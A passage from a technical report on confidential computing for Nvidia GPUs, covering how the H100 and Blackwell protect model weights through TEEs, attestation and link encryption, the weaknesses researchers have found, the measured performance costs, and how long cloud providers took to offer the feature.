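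The H100 shares much of Graviton's design. Both divide GPU memory into a protected region and an open one, and both leave the HBM unencrypted because it is inside the package. Each GPU has its own identity key and signs attestation reports, and data is encrypted when it crosses the PCIe link. However, Graviton decrypted incoming data with a program on the GPU's cores, so its users could switch to a new encryption scheme without new hardware. The H100 uses dedicated copying engines for encryption, as described in *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a joint talk by Nvidia and Microsoft in March 2023. This frees the cores from that work but limits the GPU to the encryption its engines support.

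The H100 did not adopt Graviton's central idea, a command processor that restricts what an untrusted driver can do. Its protected boundary includes a whole confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia's driver runs inside that machine. In this respect the H100 is closer to HIX, which also moved the driver into a CPU TEE, though there is no sign that Nvidia took the idea from HIX. The customer has to trust the driver, a large piece of software that Graviton had removed from the trusted computing base. But Nvidia did not have to rebuild the way its GPUs manage memory, which probably made the late request easier to meet.

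The H100 includes only a few of the protections Telekine called for. In confidential mode it turns off the performance counters, which attackers had used to gather timing data on other GPUs. Nvidia describes nothing like Telekine's constant stream of identical messages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's design, found that the driver encrypts the contents of certain messages to the GPU but leaves the details of the message queue readable. The host can therefore still observe some information about the traffic, though this does not prove that the image-guessing attack would work on an H100.

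Outsiders can only partly make this comparison because Nvidia has published few details of some components. Three years after Nvidia unveiled the H100, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct much of the architecture by auditing and instrumenting the company's software.

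## How confidential computing works on the H100

To protect a model's weights, an H100 needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as suitable CPU technologies. The weights go into the confidential virtual machine first, and the H100's confidential mode then has to get them into the GPU without the host reading them.

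Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University wrote *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and its revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. To reconstruct the design, they ran a single H100 with an AMD CPU, recorded what Nvidia's drivers sent to the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

### From reset to running a model

The server's operator switches confidential mode on by changing a setting stored beside the GPU and then resetting the GPU. Because the operator may be the attacker, the customer has to use attestation to confirm that the mode is on. The sequence for one GPU is as follows.

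1. During the reset, GPU firmware wipes the memory and registers and sets up a firewall against the host. A lock blocks all access to the memory until the wipe is complete, so nobody can use a reset to recover the last customer's data.
2. A small controller on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from code fixed in the chip and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware it loads next. On some servers a separate controller outside the GPU checks this firmware too.
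3. The confidential virtual machine starts Nvidia's driver, which supplies firmware for a second controller, the GPU System Processor (GSP). The driver has to leave this firmware in memory that the host can alter, so the GPU checks the signature on each piece before running it. The GPU also keeps hashes of its firmware and settings as measurements.
4. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a line that others can read. Both sides then derive the same 44 keys from it. Thirty-two of these belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU and use a different key for each direction.
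5. Software in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's attestation report and checks it. If the report is good, the software sets the GPU to "ready". CUDA programs cannot run before then.
6. To load the weights, the driver's software encrypts them and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach.
7. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of the HBM. The compute cores read the weights from there.

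The staging buffer is necessary because the CPU's TEE prevents devices from reading the virtual machine's private memory. *PipeLLM* (2024) points out that the encryption of that memory is separate from the encryption of data sent to the GPU.

The link encrypts data with AES-GCM, a standard method that also attaches a tag to each message. Only someone with the key can compute a valid tag, so the receiver can detect any change. As in Graviton, a counter lets the receiver detect any message that an attacker records and resends.

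### What the H100 encrypts and what it only blocks

| Where the weights are | Form | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory of the confidential virtual machine | Ciphertext in the memory modules, plaintext inside the CPU | The CPU's encryption and access checks |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Keys shared by the driver and the GPU |
| Protected region of the HBM | Plaintext | The GPU's firewall |
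| Compute cores | Plaintext | The firewall, with debugging access off |

The host can still read the small open part of the HBM, so weights should never be there in plaintext.

Published sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on server clusters, describes confidential mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU's memory. Nertney of Nvidia writes that the HBM "is not encrypted" and that the cores work on unencrypted data, and *Confidential LLM Inference* lists the H100's HBM as unprotected. Nvidia's account is the best evidence because the company designed the chip and would have a strong commercial reason to advertise memory encryption if the H100 had it.

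Nvidia relies on the package to protect the HBM from common tools such as interposers. Its threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But an attacker who succeeded, or who got through the firewall, would get readable weights.

The firewall blocks access in both directions. On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's control registers and memory through windows in its own address space. Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the register window, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 reads. Confidential mode also blocks the host from accessing the protected region of the HBM.

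A compute core that has used the protected region cannot access memory outside it. Only the copy engines can move data out, and they encrypt it first. So even a malicious program on the GPU should not be able to copy plaintext weights anywhere the host could read them.

### What the owner of the weights has to trust

Besides the host's software and administrators, confidential mode removes the PCIe link from the trusted computing base, along with the management controller that technicians use to run a server remotely. The owner of the weights still has to trust:

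- the CPU, including its TEE, firmware and microcode
- everything inside the confidential virtual machine, including its operating system, Nvidia's drivers, the CUDA libraries and the program that serves the model
- the H100's hardware, from its security controllers to the HBM
- the firmware that Nvidia writes and signs, and Nvidia's care of the signing keys
- Nvidia's handling of each GPU's identity key during manufacture
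- Nvidia's attestation services, which supply certificates, revocation notices and reference measurements

The H100's protection can be no stronger than the CPU's. The confidential virtual machine holds the plaintext weights before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine does not need to attack the H100. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, many of which required firmware or microcode updates.

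A customer cannot check some of the items on this list. For example, Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys every other copy of a GPU's private identity key once the key is in the GPU's fuses. Anyone who had kept a copy could imitate that GPU.

Confidential mode does not guarantee that the service will keep running, because an operator can cut the power or disconnect the network. Neither action reveals the weights, since the keys are lost when the GPU resets.

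### Attesting the GPU together with the CPU

The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key and uses the identity key to certify that key. It derives the attestation key at each full reset from a secret in its fuses and the measurements of its firmware. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with Nvidia whether any of the others have been revoked.

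The verifier also sends the GPU a random number, which must appear in the signed report. This stops an attacker from presenting an old report as new. The report contains 64 records, and the verifier compares their hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware.

Customers can run the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine or use Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The local verifier still downloads revocation notices and reference values from Nvidia. A site without an internet connection can store copies, but Nertney warns that stored revocation data may be out of date.

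The CPU has its own attestation, signed under a different manufacturer's authority. A valid report from each chip does not prove that the two chips are in the same server. In Nertney's procedure, software in the confidential virtual machine connects them by opening a session with the GPU and checking its report. The CPU's report identifies this software, so a remote customer who has approved it can infer that it did the check. If the software skipped the check, the customer could find out only from the CPU's measurement, which is why *C8s* treats the CPU as the trust anchor for the pair.

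More recent systems let the remote party see both reports. *C8s* puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for the whole server. For the later Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an attestation service that checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together before the customer releases any keys. Neither source describes one chip signing a statement of the other's identity. A customer could link the two reports more closely by having the CPU sign a hash of the GPU's report, but an attacker able to forge the CPU's attestation could still attach a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

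### What the closed firmware hides

Nvidia has published its kernel drivers' source code, but the GPU's firmware and most of the CUDA software are closed. Gu and colleagues used the activity of the open drivers to identify six paths that data takes between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. They found weaknesses in several of them, but none exposed a model's weights.

One weakness is that the queue of requests from the driver to the GSP is partly readable. A hostile host could also change the queue's pointers to repeat, drop or reorder requests, which might partly undermine the integrity of the computation.

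Another weakness involves SEC2, a security controller that wipes memory when a program no longer needs it. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the signal it sends when it finishes is unprotected, and the host can see it and tamper with it. Gu and colleagues could not establish why Nvidia left encryption out. They also found that large transfers between the driver and the GSP took longer than small ones, which could let the host estimate how much data was moving.

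The path that carries the weights is the hardest to inspect because programs load weights through CUDA's closed libraries. The researchers observed CUDA indirectly, by replacing the encryption library it calls. They saw CUDA obtain keys for the copy engines and SEC2 but had to infer how it used them, and they recorded the security of this path as unknown. Finding no leak there is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

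It is also unclear which parts of the GPU do what. According to an Nvidia talk, the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues also could not find out what most of the 1,042 readable registers contain or why the host needs them. They reported their findings to Nvidia and asked the company to explain those registers.

### How much speed the protection costs

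Confidential mode slows the H100's communication with the CPU, because the data must be encrypted. It does not slow arithmetic or access to HBM, which both work on plaintext. In 2023 Nertney gave the encrypted transfer rate as about 4 gigabytes per second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. The H100's HBM can deliver up to 3.9 terabytes per second, almost a thousand times more.

A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. Loading it at the encrypted rate takes about four seconds. To generate one token for one user, the cores must read all 16 gigabytes from HBM, which takes about four milliseconds, but very little data crosses the link. Encrypting the weights therefore adds time only once, at loading.

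A smaller overhead recurs while the model runs. Whenever the CPU starts a program on the GPU, the two have to protect the command as well, which adds a short delay. *Confidential LLM Inference* identifies this delay and the data transfers as the mode's main sources of overhead. The delay matters less when each program does a lot of arithmetic, such as when a server handles many requests in one batch.

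Two independent groups have measured how confidential mode affects the speed of language models running on one H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three models. Several of the researchers work for Phala Network, which has a commercial interest in TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on Google's cloud for Anonym, which is part of Mozilla. The table shows losses relative to the speed with confidential mode off. Wang and colleagues calculate losses relative to the slower confidential speed, so the percentages in their paper are somewhat higher.

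| Test | Model | Workload | Mode off | Mode on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One request at a time | 132.4 tokens/s | 123.3 tokens/s | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Batches sized by the server | 18.8 requests/s | 18.2 requests/s | 3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Phi-3 14B | One request at a time | 69.8 tokens/s | 66.6 tokens/s | 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | One request at a time | 2.5 tokens/s | 2.5 tokens/s | None |
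| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 100 requests in progress | 1.54 requests/s | 1.32 requests/s | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 10 new requests a second | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 5 new requests a second | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that confidential computing slows larger models proportionally less. Their figures fit a nearly fixed delay per token of about 0.6 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 14-billion one. The larger model takes longer to generate each token, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time. The 70-billion-parameter result is less useful because that model generated only 2.5 tokens per second, which is too slow for most services and would make a delay of under a millisecond too small to notice.

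Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which the bigger model lost more. This is probably because Qwen3 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it may do less arithmetic per token than Mistral 7B. If so, the amount of computation predicts the slowdown better than model size does. This does not explain why Mistral lost about twice as much as the similar-sized Llama model. The two groups used different software and workloads, and Wang and colleagues did not trace which steps took the extra time.

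Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 22 percent longer for the first token from Mistral and 28 percent longer from Qwen3. Most of the wait was probably time in a queue, because the test sent Mistral ten requests a second and the same type of server completed only about 1.5 a second in the group's other test. A well-run service would probably see smaller increases. The loss of throughput is more useful for capacity planning. A company that loses 15 percent needs about 18 percent more GPUs to do the same work, and Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra.

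Confidential mode slows a server much more if the server keeps changing models, because it has to encrypt a full set of weights at each change. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on one H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with confidential mode off, and latency was 20 to 30 percent lower. A developer with many small models and enough GPUs could avoid most of this loss by giving each model its own GPU.

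CPU and GPU makers plan to remove the staging buffer by letting an approved GPU read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, over a PCIe link that encrypts traffic in hardware. Gu and colleagues expect Nvidia to offer this starting with Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers with version 590 of Nvidia's driver.

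## From shipped chips to a usable cloud service

A company with its own H100 and a suitable server could try confidential mode from July 2023. Companies that rented machines had to wait until Microsoft's Azure opened its service to ordinary customers on 24 September 2024, about 23 months after the first H100 systems were due. Google Cloud took 33 months from the same starting point. *Now in General Availability*, Su's launch announcement for Nvidia, describes Azure as the first cloud to offer the feature.

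### The H100 timeline

The months in this table run from October 2022.

| Step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia releases the software in early access | 25 July 2023 | 9 |
| Azure invites customers to sign up for a preview | 15 November 2023 | 13 |
| Nvidia's software reaches general release | 23 February 2024 | 16 |
| Google announces confidential accelerators | 10 April 2024 | 18 |
| Azure reaches general availability | 24 September 2024 | 23 |
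| Google opens a preview | October 2024 or 25 April 2025 | 24 or 30 |
| Google reaches general availability | 31 July 2025 | 33 |

The dates of Nvidia's two releases come from the revision history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Nvidia did not publicize the second release until 25 April 2024, according to its *Confidential Compute* page.

Azure customers probably could not use the preview on the day Microsoft announced it. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) invited them to sign up, but Nvidia said the same day that the machines were "coming soon to private preview".

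Google has given two dates for its preview, October 2024 in an editor's note on *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* (Lugani and Porter, 2024) and 25 April 2025 in Google Cloud's *Release notes*. Some customers may have had access before the later date. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, announced support for the machines on 27 March 2025 (Huang, 2025, *Ubuntu Confidential VMs Now Available on Google Cloud A3*).

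Part of the wait was unrelated to security, because a cloud company needs time to install any new GPU. Google's ordinary H100 machines were due to reach general availability in September 2023, 11 months after the first H100 systems were due, according to Futurum Group's *Google Cloud Set to Launch NVIDIA-Powered A3 GPU Virtual Machines*. The confidential version followed 22 months after that September date. Those 22 months are an upper limit on the time Google spent on security work, since it may have put other products first. At Azure, the ordinary version of the same machine was still in preview in a single region in November 2023, according to Microsoft.

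### What filled the gap

Nvidia's early-access software was not fit for secret weights, and the company advised testers to use only synthetic data and non-proprietary models. The software gave each session a single encryption key. Once users had encrypted as much data as that key could safely cover, they had to restart the virtual machine to get a new one. Nvidia spent the next seven months improving performance and hardening the driver against attack.

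Cloud providers also needed a CPU with a suitable TEE. Google chose Intel's TDX on fourth-generation Xeon chips for its H100 service. According to Google Cloud, TDX became generally available on the company's ordinary virtual machines only on 27 September 2024, three days after Azure launched its H100 service on AMD chips. Nvidia's April 2024 list of supported CPUs included Intel's fifth-generation Xeon but not the fourth, so Google may have had extra testing to do. Choosing Intel would have delayed Azure even more, because Azure's confidential virtual machines on fifth-generation Xeon chips became generally available only in February 2026 (simranparkhe (2026), in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*).

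The hypervisor, the server's operating system and the customer's operating system also have to support confidential mode. In April 2024 Nvidia supported two hypervisors, Microsoft's Hyper-V and Linux's KVM. Linux users needed versions of Ubuntu with modified kernels (the core of the operating system), although Nvidia expected the standard Linux kernel to work from version 6.9. Nearly a year later, Ubuntu was still the only operating system that supported confidential GPUs on Google's cloud, as Huang pointed out.

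This software has become easier to install but not much simpler. In 2026 Nvidia published a tested design for running confidential workloads in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The design's *Release Notes* list nine software components, most in specific versions, and one still needs patches. Every GPU on a server must be in confidential mode, so a cloud company following this design has to set aside whole servers for confidential customers before it knows how many there will be.

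Attestation needs maintenance after launch, because an update to any measured part can break it. Google Cloud reported that remote attestation stopped working from 20 June 2025 for customers using TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP on two operating-system versions. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of AMD's attestation reports, which could make customers' own checking software fail until they updated it. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, 84 percent of respondents named checking attestations as the main difficulty in adopting confidential computing.

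Customer testing at Azure took about ten months from the announcement of the preview. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) reports that testers tried speech recognition, video monitoring, car design and analysis of bank transactions. One tester, a startup called Cyborg, said it was waiting for general availability before launching its own production service. OpenAI tested its Whisper speech-recognition models. It had already published Whisper's weights, so it was probably more interested in protecting customers' recordings than in protecting the model.

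Azure launched its confidential GPU service in two regions, one in the eastern United States and one in western Europe. A region missing at launch can take months to add. Microsoft released a newer series of AMD-based confidential virtual machines in September 2025 but did not add West Europe until April 2026. Those machines had no GPUs, which are probably harder to supply.

Neither Microsoft nor Google has published how long each job took, and several must have overlapped. Microsoft had a head start from its earlier work with Nvidia, so a cloud provider without that head start might expect a wait closer to Google's.

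### One GPU per machine

Hande recommended Azure's first service for running, fine-tuning or training "small-to-medium sized models" such as Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Llama 2. Each confidential virtual machine had one H100, the most Nvidia's software allowed.

That GPU had 94 gigabytes of HBM, according to Microsoft. At two bytes per parameter, that holds at most 47 billion parameters, with no room left for the working data of users' requests. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and needs 140 gigabytes, so it would fit only if compressed. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and would need 350 gigabytes, or at least four of these GPUs. Developers no longer publish the sizes of most frontier models, but a service that could not hold GPT-3 in 2024 could not hold those models either.

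A developer could try to split a model across several confidential machines. But in the single-GPU mode, GPUs could not communicate with each other directly, according to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025). Intermediate results would have to go through encrypted staging buffers, the CPUs and the network. This would delay every token, because each one has to pass through all the parts of the model.

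Nvidia later added a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), but Nvidia says it left the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Google's H100 service still offered only one GPU per machine when it became generally available in July 2025. Renting a confidential H100 from either cloud therefore did not solve the frontier developers' problem, even 33 months after the chip was due.

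### Whether Blackwell was faster

Azure opened the first cloud preview of ordinary Blackwell machines in November 2024 (Salvator, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Showcase Blackwell Preview, Omniverse Industrial AI*). By August 2025 Nvidia had released confidential-mode software for two Blackwell GPUs: the B200, the large data-center chip that succeeds the H100, and the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller card. In April 2026 Google announced a preview of a confidential service with one RTX PRO 6000 (IT-Online, *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI*, 2026). The preview opened on 16 June, and the service became generally available on 7 August.

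| Interval | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| First systems to Nvidia's general release | 16 months | 9 months |
| Nvidia's general release to Google's general availability | 17 months | 12 months |
| Total | 33 months | 21 months |

Google's lag fell by about a third, but the comparison is rough because the H100 lag is measured from a planned delivery and the Blackwell lag from a cloud preview. Google also used a weaker TEE on the CPU this time. Its release notes list AMD's SEV for the new machine. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory, while AMD's later SEV-SNP, which Azure used with the H100, also stops the host from tampering with that memory.

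Frontier developers have gained less, because the RTX PRO 6000 is not the GPU they would choose for their largest models. Google rents out Blackwell systems with up to 72 linked GPUs. Its release notes through 2 September 2026, 22 months after the first cloud preview, listed no confidential version of these systems or of the B200.

Companies that run their own servers could protect larger models sooner. At first, confidential mode on the B200 worked with only one GPU at a time. A user who tried eight reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, that the links between them did not appear. The user later confirmed that eight B200s worked, with encrypted links, on version 590 of Nvidia's driver. By mid-2026 Nvidia listed support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the newer B300.

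Other companies have started selling confidential computing. Vast Data, a data-storage company, launched a service on 22 September 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*). A month later, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). On a bare-metal server, the customer controls the whole operating system and does not share the machine.

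Microsoft announced a technology preview of this arrangement on 17 November 2026, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The preview came less than three months after those systems started shipping in late August, compared with 13 months for the H100. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) lists protecting model weights as one purpose. The demonstration uses four GPUs to run a 397-billion-parameter model, far larger than the first H100 service could hold.

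Microsoft describes the preview as a first step toward future products and gives no date for general availability. The demonstration checks attestations with a minimal local program instead of a remote service. If the remaining work takes ten months, as it did for the H100, customers could use the service from about September 2027. The work might take longer, because the H100 preview was already open for customer sign-ups when Microsoft announced it.

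### Private inference in production

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models for the public inside TEEs. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, three months before Azure's H100 service became generally available. Apple's system handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize their messages. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

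Apple and Google built their systems on their own chips, Apple silicon and Google's TPUs, in data centers they control. Unlike a developer that rents Nvidia GPUs, they did not have to wait for a chipmaker to finish its drivers or for a cloud company to support them.

All three companies built these systems mainly to protect users' privacy, and they promise that nobody at the company can read what a user sends to the model. To support this promise, Apple publishes every production version of its software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match the log, as Unmitigated Risk describes. When a developer wants to protect weights, its own key server checks the measurements, and the public does not need to see the software.

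A private-inference system can keep users' messages private even if the model's weights are badly protected. The company running it usually owns the model and can keep other copies of the weights on ordinary machines without exposing anyone's messages. Some of the privacy safeguards would also do little to prevent weight theft. For example, Apple routes requests so that an attacker cannot steer a chosen person's data to a particular server. Someone who breaks into one server therefore sees only the requests that arrive there, but can take all of the model's weights if the server holds a complete copy.

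The same hardware could serve both purposes if the developer kept the weights encrypted outside it and released the key only to attested servers. Google has a stronger reason to do this when its frontier model, Gemini, runs on equipment at customers' sites, because the weights then leave Google's data centers. Google began offering Gemini at customers' sites in preview on Blackwell GPUs in 2026. IT-Online reports that confidential computing hides customers' prompts and fine-tuning data from whoever operates the equipment, but does not mention Gemini's weights.

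## Protecting many accelerators at once, and accelerators from other makers

The first confidential H100 services gave each customer one GPU, but a frontier model does not fit on one. Developers split such a model across many accelerators, which exchange data constantly while the model runs. The H100's confidential mode protects data inside a GPU and data moving between the GPU and the CPU. Nvidia did not add encryption for data moving between GPUs until its next generation. Other makers have documented much less protection of any kind.

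### What crosses the links

Developers split a model across accelerators in several ways. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer and computes a partial result. The accelerators then add their results together, an operation called an all-reduce, before continuing. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can also spread their groups of parameters (the experts) across accelerators.

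Tensor parallelism produces a lot of traffic. The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers and represents each token internally as 8,192 numbers. With the usual two all-reduces per layer, each token needs 160. At two bytes per number, each all-reduce combines about 16 kilobytes, for a total of 2.6 megabytes of intermediate results per token.

Those intermediate results can reveal what a user wrote. Someone who recorded enough inputs and outputs of one part of a model could also, in principle, train a copy of that part without seeing its weights. In some systems, the weights cross the links too. During training, for example, developers often store each layer's weights in pieces on different GPUs, which fetch the missing pieces from each other as needed.

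### Hopper's gap and Nvidia's workaround

Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, through chips called NVSwitches. Nvidia's documentation places both outside the GPU's trust boundary, so a GPU would have to encrypt everything it sends to another GPU. On Hopper GPUs, only the copy engines can encrypt this data, and routing all traffic through them would slow some workloads.

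Nvidia's workaround, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted on the assumption that NVLink can be trusted. The mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. One confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs, so no other customer shares the switches. Traffic to and from the CPU still passes through encrypted staging buffers, and attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches.

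This arrangement is meant to protect against hostile software, but a person with a probe on the circuit board could still read the traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. That difficulty would deter a criminal group more than a state able to build its own equipment.

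Developers unwilling to send plaintext over NVLink could instead send encrypted data through the host, as *Confidential LLM Inference* describes, but this can be very slow. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) turned NVLink off on a newer Nvidia server and found that communication between GPUs fell to about 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, moving 2.6 megabytes for each token takes about a quarter of a second.

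### What Blackwell added

Blackwell has encryption circuits on NVLink, so data can leave a GPU encrypted without passing through the copy engines. Nvidia supports up to eight B200s or B300s in one confidential virtual machine. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight can hold roughly 730 billion parameters at two bytes each if no memory is reserved for users' data. Azure's first confidential H100 service could hold 47 billion.

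Customers no longer need to take a whole server. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang divided the switches' connections into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two customers ran workloads at the same time on two GPUs each, and each customer could see only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in one pair at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as from the CPU to a GPU.

Yin and Wang also identify a gap in attestation. The host runs Fabric Manager, the Nvidia software that sets up these groups and programs the switches. A customer can check the GPUs, their confidential mode and the connections visible from inside the virtual machine, but not which version of Fabric Manager the host ran or how that software programmed the switches. The customer has to trust the host for both. Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack, and encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals.

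It is still unclear whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, while Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects them without encryption. In their tests on a B300, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran only 0.1 percent slower in confidential mode, although a separate memory test ran 9 percent slower. Timing tests cannot show whether the memory is encrypted, because a fast enough encryption circuit would barely slow the chip.

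### Direct access to the CPU's protected memory

Two industry standards would let a Blackwell GPU bypass the staging buffers. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects changes to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential virtual machine admits a device to its TEE. In outline, they work like this:

1. The CPU's security firmware opens an authenticated session with the GPU and collects its certificates and firmware measurements.
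2. The two sides set up encryption keys for the PCIe ports at each end.
3. The host assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU locks its configuration.
4. The virtual machine checks the GPU's evidence and the locked configuration, then accepts or refuses the device.
5. If it accepts, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. If someone later changes a locked setting, the GPU leaves the protected state and loses this access.

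Besides a new GPU, the system needs a CPU with encryption circuits in its PCIe ports. The CPU must also recognise requests from an accepted device. Any PCIe switch between the two chips has to pass the encrypted traffic through. The host's kernel has to assign and lock the device, and the kernel inside the virtual machine has to check the device before giving it access to private memory.

CPU makers add this support on their own schedules. Intel's version is TDX Connect, the second major release of TDX, and Kodalapura, a security researcher at Intel, describes it as a next-generation feature. AMD's version is SEV-TIO. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access in one passage as an option for customers with compatible parts and in another as a future feature. Yin and Wang wrote in May 2026 that it had not reached mainstream software. Blackwell machines had entered cloud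 preview 18 months earlier, before the rest of the server was ready for direct access.

Direct access would mainly make transfers faster. The CPU would remain in the trusted computing base because it would still control which devices can reach the private memory.

### Vera Rubin and what has shipped

In January 2026 Nvidia announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as one machine. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network. Nvidia already sold Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs, but it lists confidential computing across GPUs only for groups of up to eight B200s or B300s.

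The main change is in the CPU. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an Nvidia representative says the Vera CPU's confidential-computing feature made a TEE for the whole rack possible. Nvidia designs Vera itself and links it to the GPUs with its own connection, so it does not have to wait for parts from Intel or AMD. But the customer has to trust one manufacturer for the CPU, the GPU and the switches.

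Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported the start of production in June 2026, and systems began shipping in late August. Nvidia's product page describes the rack as in full production. There is less evidence that customers can use the rack's confidential computing. Tech Edition names 11 cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda, but does not say which offer it on Rubin. Microsoft's technology preview on Rubin in late 2026 used four GPUs, and there is no public test of all 72 GPUs in the rack.

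Descriptions of the rack also focus on data in motion. StorageReview, for example, says Nvidia encrypts every bus "in transit", which doesn't establish whether the weights are encrypted in HBM. A large training run uses many racks, so its traffic must cross an ordinary data-center network. Nvidia offers separate software that encrypts traffic on that network at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition.

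### What the protection costs on many GPUs

Nvidia claims that Blackwell with confidential computing reaches up to 98 percent of its normal inference speed. In Nvidia's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, confidential computing reduced throughput by an average of 3.9 percent. The loss ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of request length and number of simultaneous requests, and only two combinations reached 98 percent of normal throughput.

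Two outside groups have tested Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential.ai, covers B200s. Yin and Wang of Phala, which has a commercial interest in TEEs, tested a B300. Their results depend mostly on how well the software suits confidential mode.

| Test | Model and hardware | Software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
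| Nvidia | Qwen3.5 397B, B300 server | Adapted | 1.0–7.5% |
| Confidential.ai | Qwen3 8B, one B200 | Standard | 34–39% |
| Confidential.ai | Qwen2.5 72B, one B200, ten request shapes | Adapted | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| Confidential.ai | MiniMax-M2.7 229B, four B200s | Adapted | 1.5% |
| Confidential.ai | MiniMax-M2.7 229B, eight B200s | Adapted | 2.8–3.6% |
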